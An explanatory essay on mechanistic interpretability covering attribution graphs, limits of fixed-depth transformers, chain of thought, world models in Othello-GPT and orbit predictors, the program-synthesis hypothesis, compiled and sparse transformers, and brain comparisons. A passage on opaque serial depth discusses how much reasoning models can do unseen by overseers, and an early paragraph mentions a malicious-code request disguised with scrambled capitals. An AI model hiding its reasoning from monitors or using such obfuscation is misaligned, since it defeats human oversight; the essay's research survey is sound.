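Haiku correctly picks option B when asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. Its attribution graph traces the letter B to a feature that marks it as the correct option's label, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because attention made that connection and the graph leaves it out. When a request for malicious code was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, the graph at the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of uninterpretable correction terms. The graphs also omit inactive features, but a model sometimes gives an answer because a feature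 that would normally prevent it has been switched off.

A substitute that reproduces the model's outputs may still compute them in different steps. Interventions are only a rough check on this, because they usually change whole groups of features and test only the general direction of the effect. The graphs predicted these effects fairly well a few layers after the intervention, but much less well many layers after it.

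Arora and colleagues' method needs no substitute, but it also holds attention fixed. And 257 neurons are a lot for a reader to follow when the equivalent program has two lines.

### A fixed number of layers

Programs can also repeat a step as often as a problem requires. Suppose that each of many numbered boxes contains the number of another box, except for one that contains treasure. A program can follow the trail with a loop:

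```
while contents[box] != "treasure":
    box = contents[box]
```

The loop runs once for each step of the trail, whether there are five steps or five thousand. A standard transformer with 40 layers uses all 40 in either case. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but it can use only results from earlier layers. This limit also applies to attention, because a layer can read only what lower layers have computed at earlier tokens.

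The limit applies to steps that need the results of earlier steps, and some problems have fewer of these than they seem to. A program might check whether a list contains an odd number of ones by going through it item by item, but a network can count all the ones at once. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) found that a single layer was enough for this task. On three other tasks, which computer scientists believe require sequential steps, transformers that had to answer immediately either needed many layers or failed.

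The order of the layers also makes it harder to combine facts. A program can call the same lookup function twice, but a forward pass uses each layer only once. If a model finds "Texas" in a late layer and stores the capital of Texas in an early one, it can't use the stored fact in the same pass. Studies discussed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models often retrieve the intermediate fact correctly but don't use it in later layers.

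Tests with invented facts show that language models can have difficulty combining two facts without writing out the steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained existing models on such facts and found that they could not do this with two invented facts, although they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on people's birth years. All were at least 99 per cent accurate when asked about a year they had learned directly. When they first had to identify another person, only models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 per cent. Putting 500 tokens of other text before the question removed most of their advantage over guessing.

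Larger commercial models do better on facts they already know. One question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-step questions like this and 34 per cent of three-step ones without writing any reasoning. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31 and 7 per cent.

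A chain of thought relaxes the limit. When a model writes "Texas", that token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the result of the last layer is available to the first. A model following the trail of boxes can write down one number per pass and continue until its context window is full. It can also take more than one step per pass, and *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model able to take two steps at once could in principle reason twice as deeply in a chain of the same length.

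The gain in power depends on how the chain's length grows with the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a chain that grows only logarithmically adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input lets a transformer solve more problems that require sequential steps. With no limit on length, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the usual proofs have the transformer write the machine's state and memory contents as tokens, one step at a time. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them.

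Researchers concerned with oversight want to know how much reasoning a model can do between written tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures this as the longest sequence of dependent calculations between two points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. The measure does not show whether the tokens accurately describe the calculations. Using a related measure, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) that the serial depth of open models mostly follows their number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

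A different architecture could change this quickly. DiffusionGemma is a text-diffusion model, which refines a block of text over several passes instead of writing it token by token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimated that its opaque depth is at most 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can interpret what it carries from one pass to the next, and 28.6 times if they can't.

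### A board that nobody described

Some predictions require a model to keep track of the situation the data come from. A world model here means an internal representation of that situation, such as the position in a game when the data list only the moves.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT. In Othello, a player who places a disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns each square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes Othello-GPT as an eight-layer transformer trained on the move lists of 20 million games. Its developers never gave it the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

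Probes could recover the contents of every square on the board from the model's activations. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the researchers then edited this internal board, for instance by changing the owner of one disc. The model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even though the list of moves in its input had not changed.

The first simple probes worked poorly because the researchers labelled discs as black or white. Later work found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A programmer might well choose black and white, but the network's version lets the same rule for finding legal moves work for both players.

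A probe might also score well because many discs are never flipped, which makes their squares easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by calculating how much of the board can be predicted while ignoring flips. With the labels for player and opponent, a simple probe was 99 per cent accurate and closed 92 per cent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. The network therefore tracks flips. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), cited in *MetaOthello* (2026), reported a similar internal board in a model trained on chess games.

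Researchers have also decoded the locations of cities and the dates of historical events from the activations of Llama-2, a general language model. This is weaker evidence than the board-editing result, because a model may contain a map that it seldom uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* leaves open how much models use such maps to plan routes.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force on a planet at each point. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have picked this up easily, because the force depends in a simple way on the masses and on the distance *r* between the two bodies:

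force = *G* × mass₁ × mass₂ / *r*²

Instead, the model predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe, and applied it to Othello. They assigned each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a model on a few labelled games, and looked at how it labelled others. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a model that relied on the board when learning a new task should give those games the same label. It should also be able to give different labels to different boards. After repeating this many times with new labels, they concluded that the models generalised according to which moves were legal next, and tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were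 legal on each.

This result is compatible with the edited board in Othello-GPT because the tests ask different questions:

| Test | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | Predict the board from activations | The activations contain information about the board |
| Intervention | Edit the board in the activations and check the next move | The model uses that information to predict moves |
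| Inductive bias probe | Train the model on small new tasks that depend on the board | The model also relies on the board when it learns something new |

A network could compute the board and use it to find legal moves, yet rely mainly on the list of legal moves when it learns new tasks. In the program for Dallas, by contrast, a programmer who wanted to look up the state's governor could reuse the variable `state`. Vafa and colleagues' test comes closer to testing this kind of reuse. But it changes the model's weights, so a poor result does not prove that the original network lacked a representation of the board.

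The orbit model may have failed for a more basic reason. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the released model and found that it represented space only roughly. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, and nothing in the input showed that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the model represented a circular orbit as four blurred clusters. With distances represented this inaccurately, it could hardly learn how force depends on them.

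Liu and colleagues changed the input to ordinary numerical coordinates and added random errors to the past positions during training, so that the model would be less affected by its own small errors. A model trained this way learned to fit an ellipse to a planet's path and continue it, much as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. This method predicts orbits well without calculating a force.

To get a model that used forces, they restricted its attention to the most recent positions. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

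next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

and the acceleration comes from gravity. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units where the acceleration at that distance is also 1. If it has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2, the first two terms put it next at (1.020, 0.199), on a straight line. Gravity shifts this by 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is back on the circle. With only two recent positions available, there are too few points to fit an ellipse by its shape alone, but enough to calculate the next position from the force.

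The restricted model developed internal representations of the Newtonian forces. The same kind of network can therefore learn either method, depending on how much of the past it can access. Liu and colleagues knew Newton's law when they chose the restriction, although they did not build gravity into the model.

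## Whether a trained network has learned a program

The orbit models learned either to continue an ellipse or to calculate a force, and a programmer could write each method in a few lines. Some researchers think training typically finds simple programs like these that account for the data, and that this is why deep learning works. This view is called the program-synthesis hypothesis, and it has circulated for years at the leading AI companies and among interpretability researchers. It rests on three premises: that a program is a composition of simple pieces, that the networks people have decoded have this form, and that training favours simple compositions over complicated ones.

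### Pieces with few inputs

A program that adds two 32-digit binary numbers could in principle be a single table with a row for every pair of numbers, but the table would need 2⁶⁴ rows, or about 18 billion billion. The usual method instead applies one small piece 32 times. The piece takes three binary digits (one from each number and the carry), so it has only eight cases to handle. Supporters of the hypothesis similarly define a program as a composition of pieces that each have few inputs.

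Supporters of the claim that a trained network has learned a program mean a structure that training adds. On a looser reading, every forward pass would qualify, even in an untrained network. Supporters compare the architecture to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with generic components that an engineer can configure into a particular circuit, and the learned weights to the configuration.

This definition is hard to apply to a real network. Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B reads all 4,096 numbers in the residual stream, which is a lot of inputs for a simple piece. Weights also change smoothly, while one program differs from another in discrete ways. Suppose a network computes

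output = *A*(*x*) + *s* × *B*(*x*)

where *s* is a weight. At *s* = 0 the network carries out only step *A*, and at *s* = 1 it carries out both. Training can move *s* from 0 to 1 in thousands of tiny changes, and none of them is the one that adds *B* to the program. Supporters accept that nobody has yet defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights. Some of them hope to get a definition from singular learning theory, which studies changes to the weights that make no difference to a network's behaviour.

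### How far the clean cases generalise

The best evidence for the second premise comes from networks such as the one that adds modulo 113 by rotation. Another common example is InceptionV1, the image-recognition network with the disputed cat and car neuron. Researchers who traced its connections found a dog-head detector that takes input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and a car detector that combines detectors for windows, wheels and bodywork. Many later detectors share the same early ones for edges and curves, much as functions in a program can call the same subroutine.

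These cases show that training can produce program-like structure, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because researchers publish the circuits they manage to decode. Attribution graphs did not satisfactorily explain the model's behavior on most prompts, and most of the small networks trained on modular addition failed the test for circles.

The clean examples also came from unusually constrained networks. Each neuron in InceptionV1 takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer, and the modular addition network had a single layer and strong weight decay. Supporters think these networks would have learned programs without the constraints, and that the constraints made the programs easier to read. But the constraints may be why the networks learned programs at all. Decoding more networks with the same constraints can't show which explanation is right.

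### Whether training prefers simple programs

The third premise is based on Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s. The theory gives every program that could have produced the data a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another therefore counts about a thousandth as much. No computer can carry out this method exactly, but the hypothesis is that gradient descent gets similar results by other means.

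Supporters cite a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained the same image network separately on photographs with correct labels and on photographs with random labels. It learned both sets of labels, but only the correct ones helped it label new photographs. This is the expected result if training finds the shortest adequate program, because random labels have no description shorter than a list of them. But training that favoured another kind of regularity, such as giving similar images similar labels, would produce the same result.

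Another argument is that no network could store a separate answer for every possible image, since even black-and-white images of just 20 by 20 pixels come in 2⁴⁰⁰ varieties. Image recognition must therefore have some structure that makes it manageable. Composition is a good candidate, because a network of moderate size can represent any function that a moderately sized logic circuit can compute. But this only shows that a network could represent such solutions, and training still has to find them.

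Weight decay, which pushed the modular addition network towards rotation, penalises large weights, while Solomonoff's theory penalises long programs. Both favoured the same solution in that case, but nobody has shown that they generally do. Some people who find the hypothesis almost obvious expect solutions to be only fairly simple, about as modular as a living organism, with many odd connections between the parts.

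### Many rules instead of one

Language models that do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics are the standard counterexample, and Othello-GPT may be another. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that found rules in Othello-GPT for very particular situations. For instance, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule reassigns B4, C4 and D4 to the opponent. A programmer would write one loop that searches outwards from the new disc and use it for every square and direction.

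A large collection of such rules still fits the definition of a program, because each rule is simple and has few inputs. The definition therefore can't distinguish between the two sides' views. They disagree about whether a network uses one procedure wherever it applies or many partial ones.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that conventional training tends to split a single concept into disconnected copies (fracture) and to mix up things that should be independent (entanglement). They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, and compare the result to spaghetti code, in which the same logic has been copied and pasted into many files with small differences. The ideal would be a unified factored representation, with one mechanism for each concept and no interference between them.

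### Two networks that draw the same skull

Their main experiment used networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates *x* and *y* and its distance from the centre, √(*x*² + *y*²), and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it at every pixel produces the picture. Researchers can draw each neuron's output the same way and see how the picture develops from layer to layer.

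One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. An algorithm then altered the parents' weights and occasionally added neurons. There was no fixed target, and one line of descent happened to produce a skull. Kumar and colleagues copied this network's architecture, replaced its weights with random ones, and used gradient descent to train it to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

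The networks are very different inside. The Picbreeder network becomes symmetrical in its early layers and has separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. A neuron can produce symmetry by computing a bell curve, such as exp(−*x*²). Its output is 0.78 at both *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5, so anything later neurons compute from it alone is the same on both sides. The trained network's neurons form an irregular patchwork that becomes symmetrical only at the output.

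The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in ways with no obvious meaning. The trained network might still have had tidy concepts that each corresponded to a combination of neurons rather than a single one, as sport and France did in the two-neuron example. To check, Kumar and colleagues looked at other combinations of neurons and changed the weights in random directions, but the difference between the two networks remained.

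This is strong evidence that identical behaviour, even on every possible input, does not determine how a network is organised, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. A network that has to draw only one skull gains nothing from being able to open the skull's mouth, whereas a language model is trained on the same concept in many contexts. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a single network on many skulls to see whether the patchwork disappears. People's taste also helped the Picbreeder network, because symmetry appeared in its ancestors long before the skull did and users kept choosing symmetric images.

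Having a fixed target may affect a network's structure more than whether it is trained by gradient descent. In a 2011 study, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm like Picbreeder's, but with the finished images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals.

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent answers. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three trials it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They point out that a newer model might count with one method or with separate methods that cover more cases, and its answers can't show which. They also count Claude 3.5 Haiku's approximate addition as a sign of fracture. But the model also used its lookup feature for 6 and 9 outside explicit sums, which is the kind of reuse they say is missing.

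*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to correct the problem during training. It adds a second measure of error, based on an autoencoder, that rewards networks for the regular patterns seen in Picbreeder's neurons.

### Knowledge that may not compress

A trained network may have no short description. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They suspect that most of the information in those weights can't be condensed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, despite a long history of instructional books, and however many rules a player learns, the ones left out still matter.

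Lillicrap and Kording trace the problem to the amount of detail in the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, and people know a good deal about each of perhaps 30,000 kinds of object. When the two wrote, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Printed at 50 to a page, those numbers would fill 2,000 pages, which nobody could read as an explanation.

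The argument is convincing about facts but less so about procedures. The athlete program would need a longer table to cover every athlete, but its loop would stay the same. A network could likewise have a short procedure and a huge store of facts. Skill at Go is harder to divide this way, because a strong player's judgement of a position may itself consist of thousands of exceptions.

Lillicrap and Kording leave open that someone may find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly. They set a demanding test for such a language: people should be able to use it to write a strong Go program without training one.

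### The microprocessor

Most networks look far messier than the decoded ones. Supporters of the program-synthesis hypothesis can reply with a study from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods for studying brains to a simulated MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Atari games console. They had a complete wiring diagram and could record all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

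The researchers disabled each of the chip's transistors in turn. In 1,565 cases it made no difference, and in 1,560 none of the games would start. Some of the other transistors stopped just one game when disabled. These are parts of general components such as adders, which some games happened to need during the test, so it would be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The researchers also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they knew that these had no direct connection with brightness. Other methods detected real signals, including the chip's clock. None of the methods revealed how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, a process that engineering students learn from a textbook.

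Supporters of the hypothesis conclude that a network can contain a program and still look messy if researchers examine it at the wrong level. They are right that a messy appearance does not prove there is no program, but this gives no reason to think that there is one. Jonas and Kording knew the chip was orderly because a small team had designed it that way, and their methods would presumably have failed on a system without that order too. They also advise caution about generalising from processors to brains.

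Interpretability researchers also have better experiments than the ones Jonas and Kording tried. Swapping a model's Texas features for California ones is closer to overwriting a register than to disabling a transistor, as they did. Their chip study is most useful as a warning about positive results, because a part that matters for only one behaviour in a test may still be a general component.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

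Researchers can avoid the uncertainty by starting with a program and converting it into weights. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. This program reverses a word:

```
opposite = length - indices - 1
reverse  = aggregate(select(indices, opposite, ==), tokens)
```

For "code", `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3 and `opposite` is 3, 2, 1, 0. `select` matches each position with its opposite, and `aggregate` copies the letter found there, which gives "edoc". *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler of the same name that turns such programs into transformer weights. The compiler turns operations on single positions, like the subtraction, into neuron layers, and each `select` and `aggregate` pair into an attention head. It gives every variable its own directions, at right angles to those of the other variables.

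The programs are short. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a collection of 121. The method can't produce a capable language model, because someone has to know the algorithm before compiling it, and Tracr's developers doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. They intended Tracr for testing interpretability methods on networks whose workings are already known.

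Compiled weights are much easier to read than learned ones. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover RASP code from compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the programs exactly, and over 70 per cent of the programs it produced behaved the same as the originals. They attribute this success to the simple form of compiled weights. For a realistic test, researchers first have to translate a compiled network into one whose weights are distributed like those from gradient descent.

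Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked in the other direction, from trained networks to programs. They rewrote each small transformer as an equivalent, very large RASP program, then used interventions to find a small part that was sufficient on its own. The method often recovered a simple program when the transformer could handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. This is the most direct support so far for the program-synthesis hypothesis, though it comes from small networks trained on algorithmic puzzles and formal languages.

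### Extracting Python code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for recurrent networks. These read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state *h*, the network's only memory of earlier items:

*h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ)

*y*ᵢ = *g*(*h*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the current item, *y*ᵢ is the output, and *f* and *g* are small networks. The method, called MIPS, searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly and records its hidden states. On binary addition, about 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can stand for two bits, and MIPS then looked for the shortest formulas that update them. With clearer names, the core of the resulting program is:

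```
digit = x ^ y ^ carry
carry = x + y + carry > 1
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. If both digits and the carry are 1, the program writes 1 and carries 1. The network had learned to carry as children do, though it was given no example of the method. A recurrent network repeats the same step by design, and MIPS supplies the loop around these lines from a template, so the loop was not a discovery.

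The form of the extracted program depends on how the researchers describe the hidden state. A network that must store *p* and *q* can store *p* + *q* and *p* − *q* instead, as long as its other weights compensate. MIPS therefore simplifies the weights before it searches for formulas. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, this produced a program with five variables that hold the five numbers. Without the simplification, the program for the same task had starting values such as 198 and 483 and no obvious logic.

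MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, all on lists of 10 or 20 items. The extracted programs lose no accuracy, because a task counts as solved only if the program is always right. But Michaud and colleagues left out any task that their networks had not mastered, and MIPS failed on tasks similar to ones it solved, extracting a program for binary addition but not for addition in bases 3 through 7. Some networks were so noisy that a few wrong entries in a table hid the formula. Others, such as those that found the most common number in a list, stored information in continuous quantities that did not form clusters.

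### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training so that the network would be easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This training forced each neuron to have only a few input and output connections.

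They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could while the model still typically gave the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

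The circuit for brackets is equally readable, but it has what a programmer would call a bug. The model must close a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. It detects opening brackets and averages the detections over all the tokens so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold between them separates the two cases. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model wrongly closes a long nested list with one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then also found it in dense models of similar ability.

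In RASP, a programmer could simply ask for the number of opening brackets. Compiled with Tracr, that program would differ from the learned circuit in several ways:

| | Compiled count | Learned circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the count | A separate direction for each possible number | The strength of a single channel |
| Attention | Selects exactly the opening brackets | Averages over every token |
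| Long lists | Correct up to the length set at compilation | The average falls until the answer is wrong |
| Links to other tasks | None | 283 connections between the circuit's six channels and the rest of the network |

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because current hardware and training methods suit dense ones. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect the method to reach the level of leading models. They explained three circuits in detail, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

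To learn about dense models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with simple maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's activations for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. So the dense model appears to contain something that corresponds to parts of the sparse circuits, at least for these two tasks.

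Other researchers have since started to examine OpenAI's sparse model one weight at a time. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a public viewer for the model and described Weightpedia, a related project to write a short piece of code for each weight that predicts when the weight matters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually. This is not true of dense models, where one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

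## How brains and language models differ in structure

Brains and language models both store what they have learned in the strengths of a great many connections, without written rules. People often compare a network's weights to synapses, the adjustable junctions between nerve cells. This comparison dates to the 1940s, when researchers designed the first artificial neurons as simplified models of real ones. But brains and language models differ in most other respects, from the individual neuron to the way they learn.

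### Neurons, wiring and loops

A neuron in a language model adds up its weighted inputs, bends the total and outputs one number per token. A neuron in the brain is a living cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, at irregular times. Its inputs arrive along branching fibres, which partly process them before they reach the cell body. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained artificial networks to reproduce the spikes of one realistically simulated cell, and needed five to eight layers to do it. Counts of neurons therefore don't compare like with like:

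| | Human brain | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | About 86 billion | About 460,000 |
| Adjustable connections | Roughly 100 trillion synapses | 8 billion weights |
| Language experience | Fewer than 100 million words by age 13 | About 15 trillion tokens |

In a language model's forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, whereas brain areas usually receive signals back from the areas they send signals to. This two-way signaling, called recurrence, means activity can circulate for as long as someone holds a thought.

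In place of these loops, a transformer has what Gurnee and colleagues describe as two dimensions of time. Processing runs through the layers at each token, and attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A forward pass can imitate a loop for only a limited number of steps because the number of layers is fixed.

Longer reasoning has to pass through written tokens, which carry far less information than the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector at each position has 4,096 numbers, usually stored at 16 bits each, for a total of 65,536 bits. Each token is one of about 128,000, so it carries at most 17 bits.

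### Learning and experience

Backpropagation needs information that a synapse probably does not have. Suppose two weights in a chain compute

output = *w*₂ × *w*₁ × input

with *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 2, an input of 1 and a target of 6. The output is 2, and the gradient for the first weight is

2 × input × *w*₂ × (output − target) = 2 × 1 × 2 × (−4) = −16

To adjust *w*₁, the training code needs the error at the end of the chain and the current value of *w*₂. In a deep network, it needs the weights along every path from *w*₁ to the output. Nerve fibres carry spikes in one direction, and neuroscientists know of no mechanism that sends such detailed corrections back along the same route.

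Synapses change mainly in response to local conditions, such as the activity of the two cells they connect and the timing of their spikes. The simplest rule of this kind is

change in *w*₁ = small constant × activity before the synapse × activity after it

In the example both activities are 1, so the rule would strengthen *w*₁ whether the output was too low or too high. Chemicals such as dopamine can signal to synapses whether outcomes are better or worse than expected. But these signals reach many cells at once, so they carry little information about which synapse was responsible. Researchers have proposed several ways the brain might approximate backpropagation, but nobody has established whether it uses any of them.

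Brains and language models also learn from very different amounts of language. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on as much text as a child might encounter, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard 100 million words. If a token is about three quarters of a word, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on more than 100,000 times as many.

The gap doesn't show how much better the brain's learning rule is, because other things differ as well. Children see and touch what people are talking about, and they get answers when they speak. Evolution has also shaped the brain's initial wiring, while a language model starts from random weights.

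### Memory and the body

A person's synapses change during a conversation, so the person may remember it years later, whereas a language model's weights normally stay the same. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache conclude that such a model has no episodic memory, which is lasting memory of particular events. Some products save notes from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts, which works more like a diary than a change in the brain.

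Within one conversation, a language model has a better memory than a person. Attention can retrieve what any layer computed at any earlier token, while people can keep only a few items in mind and lose them within seconds unless they make an effort to retain them. Gurnee and colleagues mention a possible parallel in the brain, which may hold some items in short-lived changes to synapses and reactivate them when cued. Even so, a transformer relies on its stored activations much more heavily than the brain relies on these changes.

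A language model has no body that occupies a place, feels pain or needs sleep. It acts only by producing tokens, while people act by moving as well as speaking. This difference could affect which kinds of internal representation are useful. A person planning to catch a ball may need a representation of the movement that no short phrase could describe.

### Predicting brain activity from a language model

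Despite these differences, activations in language models can help to predict activity in the brain. In a typical experiment, people read or listen to text in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. *Improve Language Model and Brain Alignment via Associative Memory* (2025) describes how researchers run the same text through a model and average its activations over the words that fall within each scan. They then fit a linear formula for each voxel:

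signal ≈ *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + *a*₃*h*₃ + …

The *h*'s are the model's activations and the *a*'s are coefficients. Scans are noisy, so the researchers estimate a ceiling for the model's score by predicting some people's brain activity from other people's. Many studies report the score as a share of such a ceiling, which can make the match sound closer than it is. If the model's predictions correlate with the signal at 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.32, it reaches 94 per cent of the ceiling but accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in the signal.

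Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, reported that the best models predicted nearly 100 per cent of the variation in brain responses that wasn't due to noise. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared 14 open models with brain scans and found that middle layers matched the scans better than the final layer did. That makes sense if the last layers mostly prepare the next token. Models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training, also matched better than those without it.

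Much of the match between language models and brain activity may come from simple properties of the text. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi et al., 2024) reanalysed data from earlier studies that had assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as a training sentence. Because brain signals drift slowly, a formula based only on which scans were close together in time predicted them better than the language models did.

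When the researchers kept neighbouring sentences together, sentence length and position explained all of the success of untrained networks. That success had previously seemed to show that the transformer design was brain-like. For a trained model, sentence length, position and a fixed vector for each word explained most of the match, and context and sentence structure added only a little.

In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) measured how much each earlier word contributed to a model's next prediction. They then used these contributions, instead of the model's activations, to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. The contributions explained some activity that the sound of the speech and the rate of words did not. In the final layer, the contributions mostly reflected word position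 but still matched activity across much of the cortex, so a widespread match can come from something as simple as word position.

Researchers have also tested whether the individual numbers in a model's vectors correspond to anything in the brain. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) matched each voxel in the brain's language areas with the single number that predicted it best. It then rotated each model's vectors, which mixes the numbers without losing information. The match got worse in all 12 models, with the average correlation falling from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another.

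The drop suggests that brains and models favour some of the same axes. However, a correlation of 0.07 accounts for only half a per cent of a voxel's variation, and one voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. All these studies are also correlational, like probes, so they can't rule out that brains and models carry similar information about a sentence but use it quite differently.

### The brain's global workspace

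In a paper published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues compared how brains and language models use information, and tested the comparison with interventions. They took their hypothesis from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside our awareness. A small selection of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processors. People can then talk about it, hold it in mind and use it in unfamiliar tasks. Because the workspace is limited, someone concentrating on one thing can fail to notice something as conspicuous as a person in a gorilla suit.

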